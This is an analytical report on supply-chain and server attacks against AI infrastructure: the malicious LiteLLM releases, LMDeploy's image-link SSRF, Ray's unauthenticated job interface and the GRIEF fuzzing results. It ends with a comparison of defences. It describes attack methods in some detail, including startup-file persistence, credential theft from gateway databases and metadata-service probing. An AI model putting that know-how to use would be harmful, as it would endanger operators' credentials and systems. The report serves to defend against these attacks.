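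Business customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected. LiteLLM was already using that registry for an embargoed security release. On October 27, LiteLLM (2026) announced a new private registry that would give organizations early patches for the most severe flaws.

### What the malware took

As in March, the malware used startup files to run whenever Python started. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, analyses this method. Startup hooks appeared again in November 2026, in Microsoft's Agent Framework package.

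The October malware was better suited to attacking a model gateway. Park reports that it looked for the gateway's database and copied the tables where LiteLLM stores credentials and model settings, including the keys for every AI provider. Moving those keys from environment variables to the database would not have protected them. The malware also took browser passwords, cloud credentials and the login files of AI coding tools such as Claude and Codex.

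It sent the data to litellm.dev, a domain registered on October 13, three days after the first theft. LiteLLM's real domain is litellm.ai. On Linux and macOS, the malware also installed a background program that checked every hour for more code to run.

Pip is a Python program, so starting it to install a safe version on an affected machine would have run the malware again. LiteLLM therefore told people to delete the malicious files first, then install version 1.106.2 and replace every credential that the machine could reach.

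Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models the accounts could use, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Wiz, which observed the tests, connects them to LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. By the time of these tests, PyPI and Docker Hub had been clean for roughly two hours or more, so an operator who had only removed the package was still losing control of cloud accounts.

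Wiz also counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, using PyPI statistics that leave out the container images, which were available for longer. Like the March figures, this count doesn't show how many machines were infected, so it can't establish the claim in Martin's article that tens of thousands of users were affected. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

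Both attacks used the same kind of startup file, but this is poor evidence that the same people carried them out. Researchers had published detailed descriptions of the March malware, so anyone could have copied the method. Australian police have charged two men whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

### What a careful user could have seen

As in March, the malicious package matched the hash that PyPI listed for it. A user who verified the container image with cosign and LiteLLM's public key would also have got a valid result.

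A provenance attestation is meant to show where a package came from. For a package built on GitHub, the certificate behind the attestation has fields for the workflow, the source repository and the commit. GitHub sets the source repository to the one that runs the workflow. LiteLLM runs its workflow in project-releaser and fetches the LiteLLM code from another repository during the build, so the source repository field would not contain the address of that code in any release, malicious or not.

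| Field | A normal LiteLLM release | Version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Matches the published file | Matches the malicious file |
| Workflow | The release workflow in BerriAI/project-releaser | The same |
| Source repository | BerriAI/project-releaser | The same |
| Source commit | A commit in project-releaser | A commit in project-releaser that includes the attackers' change |
| Link to the build run | A record of the run | A record that the attackers deleted |

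These entries are inferred from how GitHub issues the certificates and from the workflow named in LiteLLM's guide, not from the 1.107.0 certificate itself. If they are right, no field would have contained the name Berri-AI/litellm, and an automatic check for the correct workflow and repository would have accepted the release.

The commit field was an indirect clue. Anyone who could read project-releaser could have compared the commit with the one behind the previous release and found the changed address. Few users would do this for an upgrade, and they would also have had to notice a single extra hyphen. The dead link to the build run was also suspicious, but only from 11:53, after the package was public.

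Full SLSA provenance, which Dholakia had listed as future work, has a better place for the missing information, a list of the build's resolved dependencies (the exact code and tools that the build fetched). A complete list would have included Berri-AI/litellm, and a program comparing that name with the expected one would have caught the hyphen. However, the standard requires this list only on a best-effort basis, and GitHub's usual provenance tool fills it with the repository that runs the workflow. If the workflow writes the list itself, an attacker who can edit the workflow can falsify the list.

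After March, LiteLLM had separated its release workflow from its source code to keep test tools away from anything that could publish. This also meant the certificate no longer identified the code being released. If the workflow had been in the public LiteLLM repository, the attackers could still have edited it to fetch their own code, but the certificate would have pointed to a public commit containing that edit.

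Comparing the package with the public source code would have exposed the malicious release. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how the security company SafeDep did this on the day of the attack. PyPI offers LiteLLM as installable builds and as a source archive. SafeDep hashed every file in the source archive and looked for matching files in LiteLLM's Git history.

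The archive did not match the commit tagged v1.107.0, whose build settings gave the version as 1.108.0. Except for five edited files, it matched a commit made almost two hours later. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier genuine releases. The fifth added one line to the build settings to include an extra folder. No public commit contained that line or the folder.

Users who insisted on an exact match would therefore have rejected genuine LiteLLM releases too, and those used to ignoring small differences might have missed the important one. The source archive also left out the malicious folder, so anyone who read only the archive would have seen the added line but none of the malware.

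The installable builds were easier to judge because each listed its own files, and three of those files were not in the public source. One was a .pth startup file, which a package for calling AI models has little reason to add. A simple program that compared the file lists of 1.106.2 and 1.107.0 and flagged any new startup file would have caught the release before installation. The same check would have caught version 1.82.8 in March but missed 1.82.7, where the attackers hid their code in an existing file.

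### Why the earlier hardening failed, and what LiteLLM changed

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attackers had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later account suggests the controls were much less independent, because the owner's token let the attackers run the jobs that stole the engineers' tokens, remove the protection from the release repository and redirect the build. They could also have used it to remove the approval rule. Short-lived publishing credentials and signing then worked as designed, so the pipeline published and signed the attackers' release.

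Wang calls the incident "a strong illustration" of the danger of not replacing a key that may have leaked. The failure to replace the key explains how the attackers got in, but the unrestricted token had more effect on how much damage they did. If the Agent Platform had used an account that could only propose changes, the same leaked key would have let the attackers submit malicious pull requests, which LiteLLM's engineers could have refused. The restrictions on project-releaser had already blocked one such proposal.

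LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account that it was confident the attackers had not touched. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and outside service, including those it had no evidence the attackers had taken. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) adds that LiteLLM removed the registries' trusted links to its GitHub organization. This mattered because Trusted Publishing has no permanent upload token to revoke, so anyone who controlled the workflow could publish again as long as PyPI trusted it.

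LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23. It now tells users to trust the old key's signatures only on images published before version 1.107.0. LiteLLM distributed the new key through the GitHub organization that the attackers had just controlled, which made it harder for users to confirm that the key was real. On October 30, LiteLLM added the key's fingerprint to its incident report and said that GitHub now showed the commit containing the key as verified.

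LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key on November 15. Every release since 1.111.0-dev.3, including new patches for older versions, has a keyless cosign signature. The certificate has to name the file release.yml on the main branch of project-releaser. LiteLLM advises users to check for that exact name instead of a looser pattern, so that signatures from other workflows or branches fail verification. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log.

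Google Cloud's Binary Authorization checks signatures against a public key, so it can't verify the new keyless ones. Amazon's cloud doesn't check cosign signatures by itself when it deploys an image, so customers there have to add the check to their own deployment process. Operators who use Sigstore's controller for Kubernetes can accept both the October key and the new certificates during the changeover. The controller admits an image if either check succeeds, so they should remove the key once all their images have keyless signatures.

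Keyless signing would have limited what the attackers could do after they lost access, because there would have been no signing key for them to take. It would not have stopped version 1.107.0. The attackers altered the real release workflow, and if they ran it from the main branch, both the certificate and the public log entry would have had exactly the name that LiteLLM now tells users to look for. LiteLLM can compare the log with its list of planned releases to find any that nobody on its staff started, but users have no such list.

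## LMDeploy and Ray: attacks that arrive before a patch or without one

In April 2026, someone tried to exploit a flaw in the model server LMDeploy about twelve and a half hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main advisory database. Operators of the distributed-computing system Ray had no patch against attacks through its open interface, because Ray's makers considered that interface part of the design.

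Operators of LMDeploy and Ray had to update in time or keep attackers from reaching the server. Signatures and release checks like LiteLLM's would not have helped, because nobody planted code in either project.

### A picture link that reached the internal network

Shanghai AI Laboratory develops LMDeploy, which can serve models that accept images as well as text. When a request contains the web address of an image, LMDeploy downloads the image and passes it to the model. Before version 0.12.3, the download function did not check whether the address belonged to a machine on the operator's internal network, according to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, is a server-side request forgery vulnerability with a severity score of 7.5.

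The most valuable target is usually the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies temporary credentials from an internal address. GPU servers often have broad permissions, so an attacker might be able to use those credentials to access the company's stored models and training data. Databases don't return useful replies to web requests, but the attacker could still learn from the resulting error that a database was there.

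Version 0.12.3 blocks requests to internal addresses. Operators who could not upgrade could remove image links from requests at a proxy or turn off image models. Those on Amazon's cloud could also protect their credentials, though not the databases, by requiring the newer version of its metadata service. That version gives out credentials only to programs with a session token, and getting the token takes a different kind of web request from the one LMDeploy uses to download images.

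### Eight minutes on a decoy server

The report of an attack within a day comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Shortly after the advisory appeared, Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, set up a honeypot (a decoy server that records attacks) with a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy. The first malicious request arrived at 03:35 UTC on April 22, from an address in Hong Kong that may have been a proxy.

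The attacker sent ten distinct requests in eight minutes. The attacker first tried to get credentials from the metadata service, then looked for Redis, a database that many servers use as a cache. Next, the attacker had the server contact an outside address that logs visits, to learn whether the server could reach the internet. After reading LMDeploy's list of its functions, the attacker called one that disconnects machines in a disaggregated cluster, but the request named no machine, so it could not have disconnected anything. Finally, the attacker probed three more internal ports, including the usual one for the MySQL database.

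Sysdig describes these last probes as a scripted sweep, but they came 19 and 17 seconds apart, which is slow for a script and fits a person typing equally well. Sysdig also argues that the advisory, which identified the file, the parameter and the missing check, was specific enough for an AI model to write an attack from it. That is true, but nothing in the session shows that the attacker used AI. An experienced person would hardly have needed it, because exploiting the flaw requires no special program.

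The length of the interval depends on which publication starts the clock.

| Publication | Time (UTC) | Time until the first recorded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory in LMDeploy's own repository | April 18, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Record in NVD | April 20, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database | April 21, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig chose the last of these because people see a repository's own advisories only if they follow that repository. That choice is fair to operators, few of whom would have known about the flaw earlier. But an attacker who followed LMDeploy had three and a half days, and the decoy could not have recorded attempts made before Sysdig set it up.

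One session on one decoy can't show how many LMDeploy servers were attacked, or whether any real server lost data. Twelve and a half hours is a single observation, not an average or a minimum, and another decoy might have been attacked sooner or not at all. Sysdig says that over the previous six months it repeatedly saw attacks on AI tools within hours of an advisory, which makes a fluke less likely.

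The observation does show that at least one attacker was watching for flaws in LMDeploy, a fairly small project with 7,798 GitHub stars, about a tenth as many as vLLM. That is reason enough not to rely on monthly updates for an internet-facing server. Disaggregated LMDeploy servers updated promptly to 0.12.3 still had the unsafe pickle check described earlier, which remained until 0.16.0.

### Ray's job interface

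Ray divides a Python program's work among the machines of a cluster. A company might use it to resize ten million photos on 50 machines, and vLLM can use it to run one model across several machines. To start work, a user submits a job, essentially a command for the cluster to run. Ray's job interface did not require a password, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster.

Security researchers reported this in 2023, and it became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company founded by Ray's creators, fixed four other flaws reported around the same time but disputed this one. Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run its users' code, and the documentation told operators to keep clusters on a tightly controlled network.

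In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since the previous September. They mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs and stole credentials. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay, partly because the CVE's disputed status meant many scanners did not report it. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025, in which the attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others.

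Anyscale has a good argument about insiders, because someone with permission to submit jobs can already run any command, so a password would not protect the cluster from its own users. An operator who wants to keep two teams apart has to give them separate clusters or otherwise isolate their programs. A patch labelled as the fix for CVE-2023-48022 might have led some operators to believe that an updated cluster was safe on an open network.

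But the attackers in both campaigns were outsiders, the kind a password stops. Without one, a single firewall mistake gives them the whole cluster. TorchServe's developers had also left network protection to the operator, but they eventually required a secret token for management requests. Ray's developers added optional token authentication in version 2.52, in late 2025. Whether a missing password deserves a CVE depends partly on definitions. Leaving it out was still a poor design choice for software that holds cloud credentials and runs arbitrary commands, and that should have been clear after the first campaign.

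Anyone who updated LMDeploy within hours of the advisory would have been safe from the attack that Sysdig recorded, but installing every new version of Ray in 2024 would have left its users just as exposed. Ray users could have found the problem only by checking who could reach the job interface.

### Gateways with a default key or none

Model gateways have the same problem. In September 2026, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) described a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key, which an upgrade doesn't fix because the operator has to set the key.

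The researchers also found two new flaws. CVE-2026-59822 was in the gateway's interface for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The interface accepted any text as a valid access token, and Wiz confirmed the problem on hundreds of public gateways. CVE-2026-59821 let a logged-in user run code as root through a feature for writing custom content filters. If a gateway still had a default key, an attacker could use this second flaw to take control of the machine.

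This count is more informative than Oligo's earlier search for ZeroMQ sockets, which could not tell model servers from other programs. Wiz identified the software and whether each gateway would let a stranger in. But the scan covered only gateways open to the internet, whose operators are probably less careful than average, so the proportion that would let a stranger in is likely to be lower among all LiteLLM installations.

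### How long known flaws stay in AI projects

Few organizations could have updated LMDeploy overnight. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* provides some measurements of normal delays. It examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open language models, whose code used 482 Python packages. The researchers found 890 known vulnerabilities for these packages in Snyk's database and compared them with an earlier study of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages in general.

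| Measure | Packages used by the 52 repositories | Python packages in general |
|---|---|---|
| Medium severity | 47.8% | 64.0% |
| High severity | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| Low and critical severity together | 22.0% | 10.6% |
| Median time from a flaw's introduction to its disclosure | 56.2 months | 39 months |

The figures only partly support the study's conclusion that flaws in the AI projects' packages tend to be more severe. The AI group had larger shares of both high-severity and low-severity flaws. Low-severity flaws made up 17.5% of the AI group, more than the combined share of low-severity and critical flaws in the general group.

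Three packages, TensorFlow (Google's machine-learning framework), Django (which runs websites) and Ansible (which configures servers), also account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities. The comparison of severity and disclosure times is therefore largely between these three and everything else. It is a weak guide to vLLM, which uses PyTorch for its computations.

Developers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws. The remaining 3.1% had no fix. For more than a quarter of the flaws, then, a project that used the package could not have installed a fix on the day it learned of the problem.

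Once a fixed package was available, the model projects that adopted it took a median of 11 days, and the slowest took 502. That median is about 21 times as long as the LMDeploy attacker needed, and it understates the delay because it excludes projects that never updated. Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change that addressed a vulnerability, and the most popular projects had by far the most such changes.

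Of the 33 repositories that listed their dependencies in a standard file, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. The researchers found known flaws in 19.8% of the dependencies pinned to an exact version and in 28.5% of those with a range. This makes pinning look safer than it is, because they counted a range as vulnerable if any version within it had a flaw. A fresh installation from such a range might pick a newer version without the flaw, while an exact pin always installs the same version. The repository for StarCoder, a model that writes code, pinned a vulnerable version of Transformers, so anyone who installs from its file will get that version until someone edits the file.

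The study shows that AI developers often neglect their dependencies, but the companies that operate model servers may update theirs faster or slower. A model's repository often changes little after its release, whereas vLLM's developers publish new versions frequently. The researchers also did not test whether the projects used the vulnerable parts of the packages, so some of the flaws would have been harmless.

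### Searching for flaws that nobody has reported

An operator can't patch a flaw that nobody has found. Zhao and colleagues searched vLLM and SGLang for such flaws with GRIEF, a fuzzer, which is a program that sends another program many varied inputs and watches for failures. GRIEF sends valid requests and varies how they overlap, because a model server shares its cache and scheduler among all its users. Most fuzzers instead vary the content of a single input, often by corrupting it.

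Each test is a timed list of events. For example, one user might send a long prompt, 5 milliseconds later a second might send a prompt with the same opening, and 20 milliseconds after that the first might cancel. GRIEF changes the times, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two lists. If a list causes a long delay, a changed answer or strange activity in the KV cache, GRIEF keeps it as a starting point for more tests.

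Tiny rounding differences can make a model choose another word even when the server works correctly, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean a fault. GRIEF therefore repeats the request under controlled conditions and finds the first token where the two answers differ. Rounding could explain the difference if the original token was nearly as likely in the repeat as the token that replaced it. GRIEF dismisses the difference only if the original token is among the repeat's top few candidates and the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities is below a set threshold. For example, if the original answer has "63" where the repeat has "87", and "63" was far less likely than "87" in the repeat, GRIEF reports a fault in the server.

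Zhao and colleagues ran the fuzzer for eight hours on each server, using a very small model. The paper reports 15 flaws in total, but its breakdown by type adds up to 13.

| Type of flaw | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts the cached data behind another's answer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One request slows down everyone else's | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Valid requests together crash or stall the server | 1 | 1 | 1 |

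The corrupted answers look normal. One test question asked how many baby outfits a woman had after receiving 24, then twice that number, then 15 more. When the request ran alone, the model correctly answered 87 in all ten trials. In ten trials alongside the attacker's request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63, with a fluent explanation. In replays of the corrupted requests, replacing the attacker's prompt with unrelated text left the wrong answers unchanged. An attacker could therefore spoil other people's answers but had no evident way to control their content.

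In the slowdown test on vLLM, a single attacker slowed the server for 47 minutes without ever running more than one request at a time. Other users normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first token. During the attack, only 16 of their requests received one, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors and recovered when the attacker stopped. Monitoring that checks only whether the server is running would have missed the attack.

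GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. The crash involved LoRA adapters, small add-ons that adapt one model to different tasks. A sequence of 53 valid events left the scheduler with the wrong list of loaded adapters, and the server shut down. Replaying the sequence crashed a new server in about ten seconds.

Two of the flaws had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. Zhao and colleagues described the effects of the flaws but withheld the exact requests and timings, in some cases until the developers had fixed them. The fixes themselves are public, however, because vLLM and SGLang are open source and anyone can read the changes to their code.

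### Who should get a fix first?

LiteLLM used to release a fix publicly before publishing the advisory. The maintainers did this for CVE-2026-42208, a flaw that let attackers alter the gateway's database queries. LiteLLM said this order gave users something to install by the time they read about the problem. But an attacker can compare the new release with the old one and see what changed before most users know they need the fix.

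The company now assumes that attackers have AI models make that comparison for every release. LiteLLM argues that attacks now follow releases, whereas they used to follow advisories. It published no attack data to support this, and the LMDeploy attempt followed an advisory. The assumption is still sensible, because Wiz's researchers found several unknown flaws by using Claude Code to search all of LiteLLM's code, and working out a flaw from the few lines that fix it should be easier.

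LiteLLM tried a different approach in October 2026, offering customers a fix for a critical flaw before disclosing it publicly. The flaw affected only installations with an enterprise licence. It let anyone who could reach a gateway become its administrator and, in some configurations, run code on the machine. LiteLLM finished the fix on October 6, put the repaired versions in a private registry, tried to notify every enterprise customer and gave them credentials to download the fix. It published the fix and the advisory on October 27.

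The case for this arrangement is that large organizations can't update within hours, because they have to test a new version and often schedule the change. If a public fix gives attackers a working method the same day, those organizations are exposed until they finish testing. A private fix gives them a head start, which is more useful to operators who wait several days before installing any release in case it contains planted code.

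LiteLLM called the pilot a success but said its engineers had to build, test and publish every release twice for three weeks, which took up most of the release team's time. Reaching customers was harder than building the registry. Some did not know about the fix or had not applied it, so LiteLLM extended the secrecy by a week.

The pilot also avoided the most serious objection, because only paying customers had the flaw. A permanent registry will also have to deal with flaws in the code that everyone runs. During the pilot, LiteLLM kept publishing public releases without the fix. If it does the same for a flaw in the shared code, users of the free version who update promptly will be installing software that its developers know is vulnerable, and they won't know to restrict access to the gateway in the meantime.

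The registry leaves these users no worse off only if the flaw stays secret during the three-week wait. The AI tools that make a public fix dangerous also make it easier to find the flaw without one, as Wiz showed on LiteLLM's own code, so the wait is riskier than it would have been a few years ago. Any customer with access to the private fix can also find the flaw by comparing the fix with the public version, so a single careless or dishonest customer could expose it to an attacker.

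Keeping a fix secret also depends on the maintainer's own security. The attackers behind the malicious October release got the GitHub token of LiteLLM's owner four days into the pilot. If the unpublished fix was in one of the organization's repositories, they could have read it. There is no evidence that they did, and they seem to have been looking mainly for API keys. But the theft makes it less certain that customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the information they needed, as LiteLLM stated.

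The registry has since become permanent. LiteLLM announced that it would send fixes for the most severe flaws found in a Trail of Bits security review to the registry first, and put most of the others straight into public releases with an advisory. All fixes will eventually be public. In October, LiteLLM was still "evaluating" how to support open-source users.

Private early fixes are easiest to justify when a flaw affects a known group of customers, as in the pilot. For flaws in shared code, LiteLLM could reduce the harm by setting a short deadline in advance and ending the secrecy at the first sign of an attack. It could also immediately tell everyone about a temporary protection, such as blocking outside access to the gateway, without explaining the flaw. Even a vague warning would hint to attackers where to look, but users of the free version could protect themselves while they wait for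 the fix.

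## Which defences would have stopped which attack

LiteLLM's private registry helps only customers the company can reach before a flaw becomes public. Other operators rely on ordinary practices, and none of the eight compared here would have prevented more than four of the ten cases below.

An internal mirror is a company's own package server, which in this comparison offers only versions that someone has approved. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.

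"Prevents" means the practice would have kept out an attacker who had no earlier access. "Limits" means it would have reduced the damage or the time a server was exposed. "No" means it would have made no useful difference. The ratings are judgements based on the case histories, and they assume that the operator, not the maintainer, already had the practice in place.

| Case | Hash pinning | Seven-day wait | Internal mirror | Bill of materials | Known-flaw scanning | Isolation and login | Outgoing limits | Least privilege |
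|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Limits | No | No | Limits | Limits |
| TorchServe, 2023 | No | No | No | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits |
| Ray, from 2023 | No | No | No | Limits | No | Prevents | Limits | Limits |
| ShadowMQ sockets | No | No | No | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits |
| Triton's Python backend, 2025 | No | No | No | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
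| Transformers kernel flaw, 2026 | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No | Prevents | Limits |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Limits | No | No | Limits | Limits |
| LMDeploy image links, 2026 | No | No | No | Limits | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Limits |
| LMCache and llama.cpp ports, 2026 | No | No | No | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Limits | No | No | Limits | Limits |

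Pinning versions, delaying upgrades and mirroring packages control which new code reaches a machine. They protect against malicious releases but not against flaws in software the operator already runs, and they can delay the fixes for those flaws.

### Pinning and lock files

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package in an installation, including transitive dependencies. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match the recorded hash. A lock file would have kept a project on LiteLLM 1.82.6 throughout the March attack.

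PyPI recommends lock files for applications and warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't create one, because it records versions without hashes. Pip 26.1, released in April 2026, added experimental support for a standard lock file (InfoQ, *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support*, 2026). In *What's new in pip 26.1*, Willison (2026) locked two packages and their dependencies, which produced a 519-line file. A reviewer is unlikely to read all of vLLM's lock file, but can read the lines that change between two upgrades.

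Pinning a version without a hash gives weaker protection, because a project can add files to a release after publishing it. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so an attacker with stolen credentials can't add a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for months.

Pins also have to cover the tools that build and test the software. LiteLLM pinned the packages in its official image but let its pipeline install the newest version of Trivy. PyPI recommends pinning add-ons in build workflows to a commit hash instead of a tag, because the Trivy attackers moved tags that people had treated as fixed.

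The Transformers rating is less certain. An operator can pin a model to one commit of its repository, which protects against later changes. But if the first download was malicious, the operator will keep using the malicious version. Even a pinned settings file could name a kernel in another repository, whose contents the attacker can change.

### Internal mirrors

Many company mirrors fetch whatever package an employee requests and keep a copy. During the March attack, such a mirror would have fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8 for the first person who requested it, and might have kept supplying the file after PyPI withdrew it. The ratings therefore assume that a mirror blocks each new version until someone approves it.

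The installer also has to use the mirror alone. If it consults PyPI as well, dependency confusion is possible, as with torchtriton.

The *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework*, published by an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends bringing outside packages in through a managed repository and being able to block known malicious ones. Few companies can have someone read every package before approving it, since a vLLM image can contain more than 600. In practice, approval often means a delay and some automatic checks, but these would have been enough to stop both LiteLLM attacks.

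### Bills of materials and known-flaw scanning

An SBOM for a vLLM image might list vLLM 0.21.0 and protobuf 6.33.5, the supplier of each, and which packages require which. CISA's draft *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials* proposed adding a hash for each component. When an advisory for LMDeploy appears, an operator with SBOMs for 300 images can search them and find the affected images within minutes. An SBOM doesn't block attacks, so it is rated no higher than "Limits" in any case.

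Scanning uses similar information but compares it with a database of known flaws. It gets a "No" for planted code because the malware may steal credentials before anyone adds the malicious release to the database. A scan of running machines can also come too late. If a company ran LiteLLM 1.107.0 for an hour in October and then replaced the container, a scan the next day would miss it. A saved SBOM for the old image would still list that release, so the company would know which credentials to replace.

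SBOMs and vulnerability scanning can also miss inherited flaws. An SBOM can list SGLang without showing that one of its files came from vLLM, so it helps with ShadowMQ only because Oligo's report named SGLang. Ray gets a "No" for scanning because many scanners did not report its disputed CVE, and there was no patched version to recommend. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also suggest a bill of materials for models, which would add weights and tokenizers to the inventory.

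### Isolation and authentication

An API key in vLLM protects only web paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`, according to vLLM's security documentation. Someone without the key can still run the model through `/invocations`, a path meant for Amazon SageMaker. In some configurations, they can also pause the server or replace the model's weights. An operator who tested the chat path without the key would see the request refused and could easily assume that the other paths were protected too.

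vLLM's developers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front of the server. The proxy receives every request, checks who sent it and forwards only those for approved paths. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, for Intel's model server, gives the same advice, because that server has no access control on its request interfaces.

The optional gRPC interface in vLLM has no login or encryption, so it belongs on a private network, as do the connections between machines. Companies that serve several customers should run a separate vLLM instance for each one, because vLLM does not isolate customers who share a server.

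These measures would have kept strangers away from TorchServe's management port, Ray's job interface and the pickle sockets. Triton and LMDeploy are rated only "Limits" because their flaws were in functions that ordinary callers could use. Even with a login in place, a customer with an account could still send LMDeploy a malicious image link. For Triton, a proxy that blocked the shared-memory interface would have prevented the published attack, but a login alone would have left the server exposed to every account holder.

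### Limits on outgoing traffic

A firewall rule can limit a server's outgoing connections to the addresses it needs, such as its image storage.

Allowing connections only to a short list of exact domain names would have blocked the outside domains that the LiteLLM malware used in March and October. A looser rule allowing any address containing "litellm" would have let through models.litellm.cloud and litellm.dev.

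The malware could still have done harm with those addresses blocked. The March version also tried to spread inside Kubernetes clusters. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) and *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) report that both versions requested credentials from the cloud's internal metadata service. A rule that covers only internet traffic doesn't stop such a request. The fake torchtriton sent its data in DNS lookups, the queries that turn a domain name into a numerical address. Many networks allow these lookups even when they restrict web traffic.

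LMDeploy gets "Prevents" because its flaw was useful only if the server could contact addresses the attacker chose. A strict rule has to cover internal addresses too, or the attacker could still reach the databases. If the server needs the metadata service, the operator can't block it completely and has to require session tokens there.

vLLM has a setting for this risk, `--allowed-media-domains`, which lists the sites from which it may fetch images and other media. Its documentation also advises turning off redirects, since an approved site could otherwise send the server on to a forbidden address. The firewall rule is still worth having underneath. TorchServe had a list of allowed addresses too, and researchers found a way around it in 2024.

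Exploiting the Transformers flaw required the victim's machine to download the attacker's kernel from Hugging Face. A server that could reach only an internal model store would have failed to load it. That restriction would not protect an engineer who first tries the model on a laptop with ordinary internet access.

TorchServe is harder to rate. Its attackers also needed the server to download a file, but companies often allow downloads from a whole cloud-storage provider instead of a single bucket. An attacker could rent a bucket from the same provider, so the rating is "Limits".

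### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. It takes effect after an attacker gets in, so the whole column reads "Limits", but it can still greatly reduce the damage. For example, an attacker who compromises a server that can only read one folder of images has little to steal. According to Wang, a single owner's token gave the October attackers access to every LiteLLM repository.

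The same principle applies to build systems. NIST, the US standards agency, tells developers in its *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022) to separate and protect each environment used to make software. In March, however, every step of LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, according to Dholakia and Jaff.

Some software copies secrets to machines that the operator didn't intend to have them. When vLLM uses Ray across several machines, it copies the main process's environment variables to every worker, apart from a short list of exceptions, so a cloud-storage key given only to the main machine can end up on all of them. vLLM's developers, like Ray's, treat the whole cluster as equally trusted. vLLM lets operators list variables to hold back in a file, and its developers suggest keeping secrets out of the environment altogether.

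Model gateways are harder to restrict because they have to hold provider keys. An operator can still give each gateway its own keys with a spending limit. The limit reduces the cost of a theft, and the operator can revoke one gateway's keys without stopping other programs.

### A week's wait and a day's warning

A waiting period, also called a cooldown, makes an installer ignore recent uploads. If version 2.0 of a package is a month old and version 2.1 appeared yesterday, the installer chooses 2.0. *What's new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026) describes pip's first version of this option, which takes a fixed date. Pip 26.1 also accepts a length of time, such as three days.

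PyPI advises developers to set the wait for their whole computer. The March case supports this, because McMahon's own project limited its LiteLLM version but a code-editor plugin did not.

Services that propose dependency updates had cooldowns earlier. Depfu introduced one in 2019, mainly to reduce the number of proposed updates, according to Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Dependabot, GitHub's update service, adopted a three-day default in July 2026. Security updates skip the wait, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

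The case for a three-day wait rests partly on a review of 21 widely reported supply-chain incidents between 2018 and 2026. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that a wait could have filtered out most of these short-lived malicious releases. However, the sample favours attacks that people caught, because it can't include a backdoor that nobody has noticed. GitHub acknowledges that a wait does little against dormant code.

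Waiting to install new releases would have stopped the October attack even though LiteLLM's build system was compromised, because Machluf reported the release within half an hour. GitHub also names compromised build systems as a weakness of waiting, but this attack suggests that the defence depends more on how quickly someone notices a bad release than on how the attacker got in.

| Case | Time that matters | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
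|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 24, 2026 | Quarantined after 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| telnyx, March 27, 2026 | Quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 21, 2026 | Quarantined after 1 hour 44 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Available from December 25 to 30 | Could install it from December 28 | Avoids it |
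| LMDeploy, April 2026 | Attacked 84 hours after the project's own advisory | Fix arrives about 12 hours before the attack | Fix arrives about three and a half days after the attack |

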